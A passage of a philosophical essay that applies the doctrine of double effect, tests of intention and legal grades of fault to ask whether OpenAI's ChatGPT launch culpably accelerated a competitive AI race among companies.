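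If OpenAI used a faster race as a means of getting people to prepare for AI, the strict version of the doctrine might rule out the launch outright. Under the milder version, OpenAI would still have a defence, but it would need to show a larger benefit.

The strict version works badly for risky acts, however. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argued that absolute prohibitions may become either irrelevant or absurdly demanding when a harm is only probable. A ban on running any risk of killing an innocent person would forbid driving to work, while a ban that covered only certain death would hardly apply to releasing a chatbot. The milder version suits the launch better because it can treat a small chance of harm as a weaker reason against acting.

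### Harm through other people's choices

A bomb kills the people near it within seconds, whereas an AI race would harm people, if at all, by slightly raising the danger to a very large number of them over several years, and only because other companies chose to join in. Peter Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, describes a double-effect act as one whose bad effect the agent actually foresees, as opposed to having "merely a general awareness of a risk". The launch may not be a double-effect act under that description.

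The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke considered a similar problem in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (Rappert and Selgelid, eds., 2013). She wrote about dual-use research, which some people can use for good and others for harm. For instance, a biologist may publish work on a virus to help doctors, and somebody else may use it to build a weapon. Uniacke concluded that this is not a standard case of double effect, although it looks like one.

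Uniacke compared the biologist's case with that of a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. If the driver goes straight on, she will hit children on a crossing. If she swerves, she will hit a pedestrian. She can be nearly certain that swerving will hurt the pedestrian, she will be the one who hits him, and she cannot save the children without endangering him. The biologist, by contrast, often cannot even estimate how likely misuse is, and any misuse will happen indirectly, through another person's decision. Uniacke also mentioned the driver's lack of time, but gave it little weight, since doctors and generals often have time to deliberate when they apply the doctrine.

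All of these differences apply to the launch. OpenAI could not calculate the chance of a dangerous race, its chatbot was only one step towards such a race, and Google's executives decided for themselves how to respond.

Uniacke nevertheless saw no reason in principle why the doctrine should not cover harm that results from someone else's choices. Her closest comparison was a bartender who is careful about whom he serves but knows that one of his customers will eventually drive home drunk and may kill someone. He doesn't intend this and won't be the one driving, but he still has to consider it when he takes the job. She contrasted him with a person who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, knowing that they will torture a hostage in revenge. Unlike the bartender, who supplies the drink, this person does not give the torturers the means to do harm.

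Uniacke drew a test of responsibility from such cases. I must answer for what another person does if I could reasonably foresee it and I gave that person the means or the opportunity. I can be answerable for it without deserving blame if I have a justification or an excuse. But I have to take the harm into account before I act, and I have a stronger duty than a stranger would to try to prevent it.

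The test gives different results for OpenAI's two best-known followers. Microsoft's new Bing ran on an OpenAI model, so OpenAI had supplied the means. Google already had LaMDA and needed no technology from OpenAI to build a chatbot, but the ChatGPT launch gave it a reason to hurry.

Giving a rival a reason to hurry is not quite the same as giving it the means or the opportunity. But Uniacke presented these conditions as sufficient for responsibility, without claiming they were necessary. Suppose her bartender starts giving away drinks, knowing that the bar across the street will probably do the same to keep its customers. Although he serves no drinks there, it would be odd to say that he has nothing to do with the drunk drivers who leave that bar, especially if he predicted them.

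Mangan found that by the early seventeenth century theologians commonly applied the doctrine to "material cooperation", in which someone helps a wrongdoer without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. They also applied it to what they called scandal, in which an innocent act leads someone else to sin. So the involvement of other people does not exclude the launch from the doctrine, at least as its inventors understood it.

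They also treated probability and distance as matters of degree, not as fixed requirements. In Gury's version, an agent needs a weightier reason for acting the more probable the harm is and the closer its connection to the act. A treatise from Salamanca, begun in 1647, also requires a weightier reason when the evil is greater and when there are fewer ways to prevent it once the cause is in motion. It helps OpenAI that the harm was uncertain and several steps removed, but the enormity of the worst outcomes critics fear counts against it, as does the fact that a company that starts a race cannot stop it alone.

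*Aquinas's Account of Double Effect* argues that the doctrine began with risk, because Aquinas was writing about a defender who risks killing an attacker, and that modern philosophers turned to harms that are certain to happen. Elsewhere in the same discussion of killing, Aquinas considered deaths that occur by chance. He held that a man who causes one while doing something lawful is guilty only if he failed to take due care. That standard could apply to a race that OpenAI should have expected but did not.

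It also matters little that nobody can name the victims in advance. The bartender cannot name the person his customer will run over, but the danger is just as serious. Spreading a risk over many people does make it easier to overlook. If a decision raises each person's chance of death by one in a million, nobody will notice, but across eight billion people it would be expected to cause eight thousand deaths.

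The doctrine also has trouble with cases where someone imposes one risk to reduce a greater one, as a surgeon does in a dangerous operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the surgeon intends to impose the smaller risk, because that is how she hopes to save the patient, and that the doctrine cannot explain why she is allowed to. Part of OpenAI's plan was similar. It deliberately exposed people to a flawed chatbot so that they would experience the downsides of AI while the stakes were low. But a patient can usually refuse an operation, whereas people can be harmed by an AI race even if they never use ChatGPT.

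Briggle doubted that the doctrine helps much in practice with dual-use research. The scientists seldom intend harm, so the conditions on intention and means rarely determine whether the research is permissible. That depends mostly on weighing uncertain benefits against uncertain dangers, for which he preferred methods such as risk assessment. Uniacke herself wondered at the end of her chapter whether her conclusions require the doctrine.

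This scepticism is fair for a virologist, who would gain nothing from a bioweapon attack. It is less convincing for a company that might gain from a race, either through publicity and investment or because alarm about AI would lead people to prepare for it. It is therefore at least worth asking whether OpenAI wanted or needed a race. The doctrine also requires considering alternatives beyond launching or not launching. It applies only loosely to the launch, and is more useful for raising these questions than for giving an automatic verdict.

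### The conditions applied to the launch

With Walzer's addition, there are five questions to ask about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

- Leaving its effects on competitors aside, was releasing the chatbot to the public a good or at least a morally neutral thing to do?
- Did OpenAI intend to help people prepare for AI, and did it avoid aiming at a faster race, whether that meant powerful AI arriving earlier or rivals lowering their safety standards?
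- Could the launch have helped people prepare even if no competitor had reacted to it, or did the plan need the race in order to work?
- Given what OpenAI knew or should have known, was the help it expected to provide valuable enough to justify the risk of each kind of acceleration?
- Did OpenAI look for safer ways to achieve the same good, and was it willing to give up money, users or its lead to make a dangerous race less likely?

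## Was a faster race a side effect or a means?

Even if OpenAI sincerely wanted to help people prepare for AI, it may also have wanted a race, or needed one for its plan to work. Under Mangan's second and third conditions, the agent must not intend the bad effect, and the good effect must not come about through the bad one. A company has no single mind, so the best evidence of its intentions is the plans its leaders adopted and acted on. I assume for now that the plan OpenAI described in public was its real one.

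### Two tests of intention

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman gives his own version of the two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces. His terror bomber attacks a school. The other pilot attacks a munitions plant next to a school, after he has "worried a lot" about the children. Bratman's test is what role the children's deaths play in the rest of each man's planning.

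The pilot who targets the school has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are in class. He will reject any other plan that might lead the enemy to evacuate them. If they move to a different building, he will follow them. The other pilot does none of this.

The other standard test is counterfactual. Kamm (2025) explains in *Intention and Genocide* that we imagine the act would not have the effect in question. If that would give the agent at least some reason to call off the act, or to switch to one that did have the effect, then the agent intended the effect. If the change would make no difference to the agent, the agent merely foresaw the effect. Some reason is enough because people can have more than one aim. An army that wants to destroy a bridge and also to kill the villagers beside it may still bomb the bridge after the villagers have fled. But if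 it switches to an equally useful bridge with villagers beside it, the switch shows that it also aims to kill villagers.

### Lower safety standards at rivals

Suppose OpenAI's leaders had learned just before the launch that Google would respond with its own chatbot but would test it as thoroughly as ever. They would have had no reason to cancel, because the launch would still have helped people adapt. Teachers would still have encountered ChatGPT in their pupils' homework, and lawmakers would still have had a working system to ask questions about. OpenAI might even have been pleased, since thorough testing would have delayed Google's chatbot.

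By Bratman's test, too, lower standards at rivals look like a side effect. There is no public sign that OpenAI tried to make Google shorten its safety reviews, or that it would have tried something else if Google had not shortened them.

Nadella's remark that he wanted to make Google dance is weak evidence that OpenAI used a faster race as a means to its goals. He was speaking for Microsoft, ten weeks after the launch, and a company can want its rival to respond without wanting it to be careless. A better objection comes from the fire alarm argument: if a careless competitor's chatbot did something frightening, it might shock people into preparing. But ChatGPT had enough faults of its own for people to learn from, so OpenAI's plan did not depend on Google adding more.

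### The earlier arrival of powerful AI

OpenAI would find it harder to call the earlier arrival of powerful AI a side effect, because its February 2023 footnote counted short timelines as part of the safest path. If OpenAI had learned that the launch would teach the public a great deal but not change the date of AGI, the argument for a gradual transition would have been just as strong. But anyone at OpenAI who already held the view in the footnote would have had one less reason to launch, and on Kamm's wording that may be enough for them to count as intending the earlier date.

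OpenAI also behaved like a company that intended to build AGI soon. It had been seeking much more computing power since about 2017, it took Microsoft's money, and Altman later approached investors about making more chips. It kept looking for new ways to speed up its work, as Bratman would expect of someone who intends a result.

This doesn't show that OpenAI released ChatGPT in order to reach AGI sooner. Suppose a woman who is training for a marathon cycles to work because the buses are on strike. The ride makes her fitter, and she wants to be fitter, but she is cycling to get to work. To show that the launch was a means to earlier AGI, a critic would need evidence about the decision itself, such as a memo recommending the release because it would attract investors. The accounts OpenAI's leaders have given don't suggest such a deliberate plan, since they nearly held the product back and nobody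 there especially liked it.

OpenAI's strongest reply is that its preference for short timelines gave it a reason to avoid a race. Altman favored short timelines partly because they seemed to make coordination easier, and coordination gets harder as more companies compete. Someone who wanted AGI soon for that reason would want OpenAI to advance quickly while its rivals stayed out of the race.

This is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI intended a race, but a poor one to the charge that it wanted AGI early, because OpenAI was aiming at AGI and some of its staff thought reaching it sooner would be safer. The extra speed from rivals' reactions was most likely a side effect of the launch, though some people at OpenAI had a reason to welcome it.

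### How close is too close?

OpenAI could also say that it never aimed at anything bad, because it thought early AGI would be safer. But early AGI means less time before AGI, and it is unclear whether a company can aim at one without aiming at the other.

Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and usually introduce it with a story by Philippa Foot, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes in full. A large man leading a party of cavers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind them. The others have a stick of dynamite, and in one version of the story the man would survive if they left him alone. They blow him up, then say they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him.

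Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying where to draw the line. The cavers pass the counterfactual test, since they would be delighted if the man survived the explosion. Jonathan Bennett found a similar excuse for the terror bomber, who only needs the civilians to look dead until the war is over. Stuchlik (2021) states the objection in *The Closeness Problem*. Intentions are so fine-grained that an agent almost never has to intend harm, so without some further rule the doctrine would condemn almost nobody.

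FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, proposed such a rule. He distinguished harms that a person's means merely causes from harms that it constitutes. If someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track and it kills a man farther along, turning the trolley causes his death but is a separate event, so the person can intend to turn it without intending to kill him. For the man in the cave, however, being blown to bits constitutes death, so anyone who knows this and intends to blow him to bits also intends to kill him.

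On FitzPatrick's account, OpenAI cannot separate an earlier date for AGI from a shorter wait. If AGI arrives in eight years instead of twelve, that alone means people have four fewer years before it.

But a shorter wait for AGI does not have to mean less time to adapt. Suppose that without the launch, AGI would have arrived in twelve years, but people would have ignored AI for the first five and had only seven to prepare. If the launch means AGI arrives in eight years but people start preparing at once, they have all eight. Whether they end up worse prepared depends on when they start and how well they use the time. An earlier date may cause poor preparation, but it is not the same thing, so OpenAI could have intended the earlier date without intending to leave people unprepared.

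FitzPatrick's treatment of other people's choices also helps OpenAI. He imagined a teacher who fails a student at a university where, under the rules, getting a failing grade constitutes losing eligibility for financial aid. Yet the teacher may think the policy unfair and intend only to give the grade the student earned. FitzPatrick suggested that the teacher can disown the loss of eligibility because the administration made the rule. OpenAI has an even better case for disowning its rivals' haste, because no rule tied the launch to their response, and Google's executives had to decide to hurry.

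None of this would make the launch permissible. In an example FitzPatrick took from Bennett, a politician weakens a trade union in December to prevent a strike at Christmas, knowing that the union will later collapse as a result. The politician does not intend the collapse, but we can still say he should not have caused it.

### One demonstration for everyone

The launch helped people prepare by showing them what AI could do, but OpenAI could not show the public without also showing its competitors. An answer that startled a minister could also make an investor or a manager at Google think about how many people would pay for it. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, which made it hard for both governments and Google to ignore.

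The good effect and the harm therefore both came about through public attention, but sharing a mechanism does not make the harm a means. Aspirin eases pain and irritates the stomach through the same chemical action, but nobody takes it for the irritation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another version of the third condition, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which requires the good effect to follow from the act at least as directly as the bad one. Aspirin satisfies that condition, and so does the launch if people learned about AI from ChatGPT itself.

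FitzPatrick's discussion of area bombing is less favorable to OpenAI. He argues that a pilot who flattens a whole district to kill one militant cannot claim to have aimed only at the militant. The pilot chose a weapon that could not spare anyone, and destroying the district constitutes destroying the people in it. A public launch likewise cannot exclude anyone, so by this reasoning OpenAI must have intended to inform its rivals along with everybody else. But informing a rival is not in itself a harm. The harm began with a further step, when companies decided to move faster or test less.

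A more serious possibility is that governments acted because they saw companies racing, not because they had tried a chatbot. The launch would then have led to new rules by causing a race that alarmed governments. The good would have come through the harm, which Mangan's third condition forbids.

There is some evidence that the race prompted part of the preparation that followed ChatGPT, some of which would make little sense without a race. When OpenAI's founders proposed an international inspection body in May 2023, they argued that the number of developers was rising fast. OpenAI's request in November 2025 that leading laboratories share ways to "reduce race dynamics" was even more plainly a response to competition.

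Still, what happened doesn't reliably show what OpenAI planned. Suppose a pilot bombs a factory, and historians later discover that the enemy surrendered out of grief for the civilians killed in the raid, not because it had lost the factory. That discovery would not make the pilot a terror bomber. It makes more sense to apply the third condition to the agent's plan, and OpenAI's stated plan could have worked without a race. If Google had kept LaMDA to itself for another three years, people could still have used ChatGPT, worried about it and asked their governments to act.

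### Launching because rivals would follow

But suppose OpenAI's leaders thought governments would ignore one company's chatbot, and released ChatGPT only because they expected other companies to follow and force governments to pay attention. There is no evidence that they reasoned this way, but if they did, the counterfactual test would imply that they intended the race, because they would have called off the launch if they hadn't expected one.

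Kamm thinks the test can go wrong in such cases. In her example, pilots bomb a military facility that the local community could quickly rebuild but won't, because it will be grieving for civilians killed in the raid. If the pilots knew that the civilians would survive, they would cancel the raid as pointless. Kamm argues that the pilots act *because* the deaths will occur, but not *in order to* bring them about. Similarly, a person may decide to go on living because she will not be in pain, without living in order to avoid pain.

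Kamm adds another test to tell the difference. Suppose the pilots find out after the raid that the civilians survived. If they would do nothing more to kill them, even if it were easy, safe and impossible to detect, they never intended the deaths. Similarly, suppose Google had not reacted to ChatGPT. If OpenAI would not have secretly provoked it, perhaps by getting impressive user numbers to Google's board, then OpenAI did not intend the race, even if it was counting on one.

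Kamm's example only partly fits the launch. In her case, the bombs destroy the facility and the deaths only keep it destroyed. Similarly, ChatGPT might have won governments' attention by itself, with the race only keeping them interested. But if governments would have done nothing without a race, then the race produced the good effect rather than just sustaining it. If OpenAI was counting on the race to do that, it would find it much harder to call the race a side effect.

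OpenAI could argue that it needed only the appearance of a race. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, discusses a case by Mark Johnston that tests this kind of excuse. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that register nuclear explosions over civilian targets. The attackers set off real bombs to produce the signal, but the deaths do nothing to bring about the surrender, because the enemy would surrender at the signal alone. Delaney suggests that a rational person cannot intend to detonate a nuclear weapon over civilians without intending to kill them, although he admits that nobody has precisely defined this sort of closeness between the two. A company that deliberately started a real race to get headlines about one would have an equally bad excuse. But releasing a chatbot is less tightly linked to a race than a nuclear explosion is to the deaths of the people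 beneath it, so a release alone does not prove that the company planned to start one.

Delaney also warns against "backsolving", which means deciding whether an act was permissible and then classifying its effects as intended or merely foreseen to fit. The tests are useful only if we apply them before reaching a verdict. People who think the launch was reckless may be too quick to call the race part of the plan, and OpenAI's admirers too quick to call it a side effect. Psychologists have found the first bias in experiments.

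### Using people for a purpose

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) thought defenders of double effect could avoid the problem of closeness by not requiring that the agent intend harm. He defined *direct agency* as deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose, when that involvement leads to their being harmed. In *indirect agency*, the agent either has no such use for the victims or uses them in a way that does not contribute to the harm. Direct agency needs a stronger justification because the agent treats the victims as if they were available for his purposes. The terror bomber's agency is direct even if he needed the civilians only to look dead, because he needed to involve them in the explosion that killed them.

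Quinn's definition may count against OpenAI. Read literally, it might make the release of ChatGPT a case of direct agency, even if OpenAI had no use for the race. OpenAI deliberately got people to use ChatGPT, and their use served its purpose, because they were supposed to learn from the experience. Their use also made ChatGPT popular, which alarmed Google and attracted investors. If the resulting race eventually hurts some of those users, they will have been harmed partly through their own involvement in OpenAI's plan.

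Fischer and his co-authors argued that the definition is too broad. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting nearby. Jack gets Sam to leave by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse, and on the way there Sam dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack involved Sam in something for his own purposes, Sam died as a result, and Jack even violated Sam's right not to be deceived. Yet double effect is hardly meant to condemn people like Jack.

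A narrower definition might require that the harm come from the same aspect of people's involvement that was useful to the agent. This would help OpenAI, because what people learned from ChatGPT was useful for preparation, while the number of people using it drove the race. But Fischer and colleagues point out that it would also help the terror bomber, who could say that the useful aspect was that people looked dead. To rule out this defense, Quinn would have to explain how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected, which is the problem he wanted to avoid.

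OpenAI has two better replies under Quinn's account. First, FitzPatrick thinks Quinn must have meant only harm that the agent knows the involvement will bring, and in November 2022 a harmful race was at most a risk. Second, Quinn limited direct agency to cases in which the agent violates someone's rights. Without this limit, a commander in a just war would be guilty of direct agency whenever soldiers died following his orders. Offering adults a free chatbot that they can stop using at any time violates no obvious right. The race could still harm people who never used ChatGPT, but that harm would be indirect because OpenAI did not involve them in anything.

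The reply about rights is weaker against *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless 2014), which keeps Quinn's distinction but gives it a different basis. For Quinn, the special objection to using people depends on violating some other right of theirs. Nelkin and Rickless instead defend an independent right not to be used in this way. A user could then object to serving as proof of demand in a commercial race even if OpenAI had violated none of her other rights. OpenAI could answer that it wanted her to learn about AI, and that its plan did not depend on her impressing Google.

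Nelkin and Rickless also restrict their principle to cases where some harm is unavoidable and the agent chooses the least serious harm. If OpenAI could have prepared people just as well with a slower or smaller release, the principle does not cover the launch, and OpenAI would have to explain why it did not choose the safer option.

In later work they rejected FitzPatrick's solution, partly because he does not define what it is for one thing to constitute another. FitzPatrick had anticipated this sort of complaint. He accepted that there would be grey areas and compared them to dusk, which does not stop us from telling day from night. But *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, a recent survey of the objection's different forms, concludes that the strongest one remains unsolved. The case for calling the race a side effect is therefore better supported than any general theory of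 how to tell side effects from means.

### If OpenAI did want a race

Even if a document proved that OpenAI had wanted a race all along, Kamm would not conclude that the launch was wrong. She describes a bystander who sees a criminal attacking an innocent person. Helping is so risky that the bystander has no duty to do it, and he is about to walk on when he recognises the attacker as an enemy. He steps in only because he wants to hurt the attacker. Kamm thinks he may do so despite his ugly motive, because injuring the attacker is the only way to save the victim.

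The launch could be permissible for the same reason. If it was necessary to protect people and did not impose excessive risks, a secret wish for a race would be grounds for criticising OpenAI but would not make the launch wrong. If the launch was wrong for other reasons, such as exposing people to too much danger, Kamm allows that a bad intention could make it a more serious wrong.

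## What OpenAI foresaw and should have foreseen

A faster race was probably not part of OpenAI's plan, but the company may have foreseen it. Double effect mainly applies to harm that an agent foresees, and OpenAI's staff have often said that ChatGPT's success surprised them. Whether their surprise reduces OpenAI's blame depends on what they failed to expect and whether they should have expected it.

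### Warnings before the launch

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it had worried for more than four years that a race could compromise safety. In its April 2018 charter, it expressed concern that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

The charter is weaker evidence of what OpenAI foresaw about the launch itself, because it was about the last stretch before AGI, and OpenAI could have expected a race then without expecting one at launch. But the companies that compete in the last stretch will be the ones that gathered money, chips and customers earlier. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, and it should have expected its rivals to believe the same about themselves.

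OpenAI may also have felt competitive pressure itself. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) quotes a former employee who said that the company had limited access to its image generator Dall-E 2 for fear of misuse, then quickly reversed the decision when Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI replied that it had widened access only after careful testing. If the former employee is right, OpenAI had loosened its own restrictions because of competition only months before it gave Google a reason to hurry.

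Competition seems to have influenced the ChatGPT launch as well. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot but changed its mind, partly because of the excitement around tools like Stable Diffusion, according to a Forbes account that Willison quotes. Willison also summarised a New York Times story as saying that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. If OpenAI hurried for that reason, it knew that AI companies react to each other's launches.

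### How little attention the staff expected

But rivals are unlikely to race to copy a product that few people want, and most of OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to be a minor release. The day before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess was 100,000, about a tenth of the number who signed up in the first five days.

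They had reasons to expect so little. Developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, for months. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), the host Andrew Mayne, a former employee, recalled that the chatbot looked no more capable on standard tests and that only the interface had changed. Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI, said in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the company had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Early testers had not been enthusiastic either. Brockman told Kahn that they weren't sure what to talk to it about.

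Staff had also been using a better model, GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, and after a few months with it they found GPT-3.5 disappointing. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the podcast that Sutskever asked the chatbot ten hard questions the night before the launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Most of these accounts date from after the launch, when claiming surprise made a good story and a convenient defence. Still, OpenAI behaved like a company that expected few visitors. It ran out of specialised chips and database connections, and the site kept going down. Mayne says that Altman told staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that the excitement would die down.

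### What Altman expected

Altman seems to have expected more of ChatGPT than his colleagues did. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said he had thought it would do well, but the scale of its success was a shock. He had seen developers chatting with OpenAI's models in a test area called the Playground, even though the models were bad at it. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), he recalled that by late 2022 the company's conviction that people wanted to talk to the model "had gotten really strong".

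OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Altman told Stratechery that he and some others came to think that if the public got GPT-4 and the chat interface at the same time, people would feel that a machine had basically passed the Turing test, Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can converse like a person. So they released the interface first, with a weaker model, and planned to release GPT-4 in January.

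This supports OpenAI's claim that it wanted people to adapt in small steps. But it also means Altman expected the full product to amaze the public and intended to release it about two months later. If his memory is accurate, OpenAI was surprised mainly by how early the excitement came and how little it took to cause it. Altman similarly wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that the company "always knew, abstractly" that an AI revolution would begin at some point, but did not expect ChatGPT to begin it.

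Altman's memory of having been right deserves some suspicion, and it fits badly with his remark at the Christmas party. But he made the decision over objections. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quotes him as recalling that his team told him, "It's a bad decision. It's not ready." If we are judging Altman, the low expectations of the people he overruled are not much of a defence.

Their reported objections were about quality. No published account describes a pre-launch discussion of what Google might do or whether it would cut its safety reviews.

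### Four grades of fault

In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state criminal laws. The Code grades fault by a person's state of mind. These grades can help us judge the launch without treating it as a crime. The table applies them to a man who burns leaves near his neighbour's wooden fence, and then to OpenAI.

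| Grade | The man with the leaves | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | He wants the fence to burn. | It launched ChatGPT in order to start a dangerous race. |
| **Knowledge** | He doesn't want the fence to burn, but is practically certain that it will. | It was practically certain that a dangerous race would follow. |
| **Recklessness** | He notices the wind and lights the fire anyway, without a good enough reason. | It recognised a substantial risk of such a race and launched anyway, without a good enough reason. |
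| **Negligence** | He never thinks about the wind, though a careful person would. | It never thought about such a race, though a careful company would have. |

The Code adds two conditions that make the lower grades harder to prove. The risk must be "substantial and unjustifiable", so a surgeon who knowingly performs a dangerous but necessary operation is not reckless. The person must also depart grossly from the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person, which excludes small lapses.

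The earlier tests of intention gave no good evidence that OpenAI's purpose was to speed up the race, and its staff's predictions make it very unlikely that OpenAI knew the release would do so. Staff who expected 5,000 likes could hardly have been practically certain that Google would reorganise in response.

Recklessness is harder to rule out. A betting pool records people's best guesses, and a person who thought ChatGPT had one chance in twenty of becoming a sensation would still have bet on a low number. One chance in twenty of setting off a dangerous race might be substantial, given how bad the result could be. But the Code also requires the person to disregard the risk consciously, and the charter shows only that OpenAI had thought about races in general. Most people would call a doctor careless rather than reckless if she learned in medical school that a drug is dangerous with alcohol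 and, years later, prescribed it without thinking to ask whether the patient drank. The same applies to OpenAI, though a memo from November 2022 about Google's likely reaction would change that verdict.

That leaves negligence or no fault, and the experience of OpenAI's competitors is some evidence for no fault. Neither Google nor Meta had concluded that its own chatbot would transform the industry, and Meta's had just attracted little interest. A reasonable company could therefore have expected ChatGPT to be a modest success at best.

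But OpenAI could have asked what would happen if the launch succeeded without predicting that it would. Predicting the success was hard, and nearly everyone got it wrong, but the likely consequences were much easier to work out. Google made most of its money from search, a popular chatbot might threaten that business, and Google had LaMDA ready. OpenAI also had less excuse than most companies for trusting its low forecast, because it had already been wrong about how people would use GPT-3. According to Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, OpenAI had feared that people would use the model for political disinformation, but the most common abuse turned out to be advertising spam. It also had not foreseen that so many people would use the model to write code. OpenAI treats such mistakes as a reason to release models and learn from them, but they were an equally good reason to plan for a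 launch that went far better than expected.

### When ignorance is a fault

Suppose OpenAI didn't think of a race in November 2022. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be to blame for harm they did not have in mind, and much of the modern debate goes back to a case in Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, thinking this is best for the baby, and the baby goes blind. A recent issue of a medical journal had warned of this danger, but he had not read it. If he is to blame, it must be because of the earlier failure that left him unaware of the danger, which Smith called the "benighting act".

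The best candidate for a similar failure to inquire by OpenAI is that it did not consult people whose job was to ask awkward questions. A nonprofit board governed the company and had the power to put safety ahead of profit. Helen Toner, then a member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Another former member, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Some employees in safety roles didn't notice the launch.

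Neither witness is neutral. Toner was on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, while Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But their accounts match what OpenAI's own people say about the pace. Altman approved the launch only about two weeks beforehand, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled that work on it had begun only weeks earlier.

The comparison with the doctor is still imperfect, because his journal contained the answer, whereas no expert could have looked up how many people would want a chatbot. OpenAI's board might have expected as little interest as everyone else did. A failure to inquire matters only if inquiry would probably have revealed the danger. Inquiry probably would not have revealed how popular ChatGPT would become, but it probably would have revealed how Google would react to a popular chatbot, since an hour's discussion among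 people who had read the charter might have been enough.

On Michael Zimmerman's and Gideon Rosen's view, even this would not make OpenAI blameworthy. Zimmerman argued in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Rosen in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from neglecting an earlier duty, such as reading a journal. But if they didn't realise that the neglect was wrong, they acted from ignorance then too, and we have to ask whether they were to blame for that ignorance. So they are blameworthy only if their ignorance traces back to something they did knowing it was wrong.

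On this view, a critic would have to find someone at OpenAI who thought they should ask the board about releasing ChatGPT and decided not to. Nobody has produced evidence of that. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT seemed too minor to raise with the board, so OpenAI never held the discussion that might have changed its mind.

By this argument, the doctor is blameless if he sincerely thought his old training was enough. So are most people who cause harm through carelessness, since they seldom decide to be careless. Rosen accepted much of this and concluded that we can rarely be confident that anybody deserves blame. Anyone who defends OpenAI this way should be ready to excuse Google's haste too.

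William FitzPatrick's account of closeness helped OpenAI earlier, but his view of ignorance helps it less. In *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008), he argued that people can be to blame for ignorance they never knowingly chose, provided they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of faults such as overconfidence or a lack of curiosity. This seems closer to how people ordinarily judge each other. They would still blame a father who never wondered whether the garden pond was dangerous for his toddler.

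By FitzPatrick's standard, OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success partly excuses the launch, because the company could not reasonably have been expected to know that ChatGPT would be a sensation. But OpenAI had written about races, had felt competition itself and knew how poor its forecasts were, so it could have been expected to ask what would happen if ChatGPT became one. Failing to ask was careless, though perhaps not the gross departure from reasonable conduct that the Code requires.

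### Judging each release separately

Surprise was a good excuse for OpenAI for a few weeks at most. According to Turley, its staff wondered on the first day whether their dashboard was broken, and by the fourth they thought ChatGPT would change the world. Reporters wrote about Google's "code red" before the end of December. On 25 January 2023, Kahn reported that Google was planning 20 new AI products and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. By then, anyone at OpenAI who read the news knew that a competitor was speeding up and might be lowering its standards.

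By January, taking ChatGPT offline would not have undone the launch, because Google would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot like it. Chen says of releases in general that "if you need to revert something, that's fine". That is true of a faulty model, which a company can withdraw overnight. OpenAI could still decide what to release next, and that month it opened a waiting list for a commercial version.

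On 7 February, Microsoft launched the new Bing, which Altman has since confirmed ran on GPT-4. He told Stratechery that by then he had "some hope" that OpenAI would disrupt Google's search business. He could hardly have hoped for that without expecting Google to fight back. Later that month, OpenAI named an unsafe race among the downsides of deployment. When it released GPT-4 under its own name on 14 March, the accompanying safety document had a section on acceleration.

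For these releases, OpenAI can no longer claim that it did not foresee the danger, so negligence is no longer the right category. Releasing GPT-4 was reckless if the risk was substantial and the benefits did not justify it. If the benefits did justify it, OpenAI was like the surgeon. Zimmerman and Rosen would also accept the defence that OpenAI sincerely believed it was doing right, which is different from claiming that it did not foresee the danger.

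Traditional English and American law treated dog owners in a similar way. Under what lawyers sometimes call the one-bite rule, an owner was usually not liable the first time his dog bit someone, because he had no reason to think it dangerous, but after that he could not claim to be surprised. An owner who had seen his dog lunge at people, however, could be liable for the first bite too. OpenAI's charter and its experience with Dall-E 2 were warnings like the lunging, though milder.

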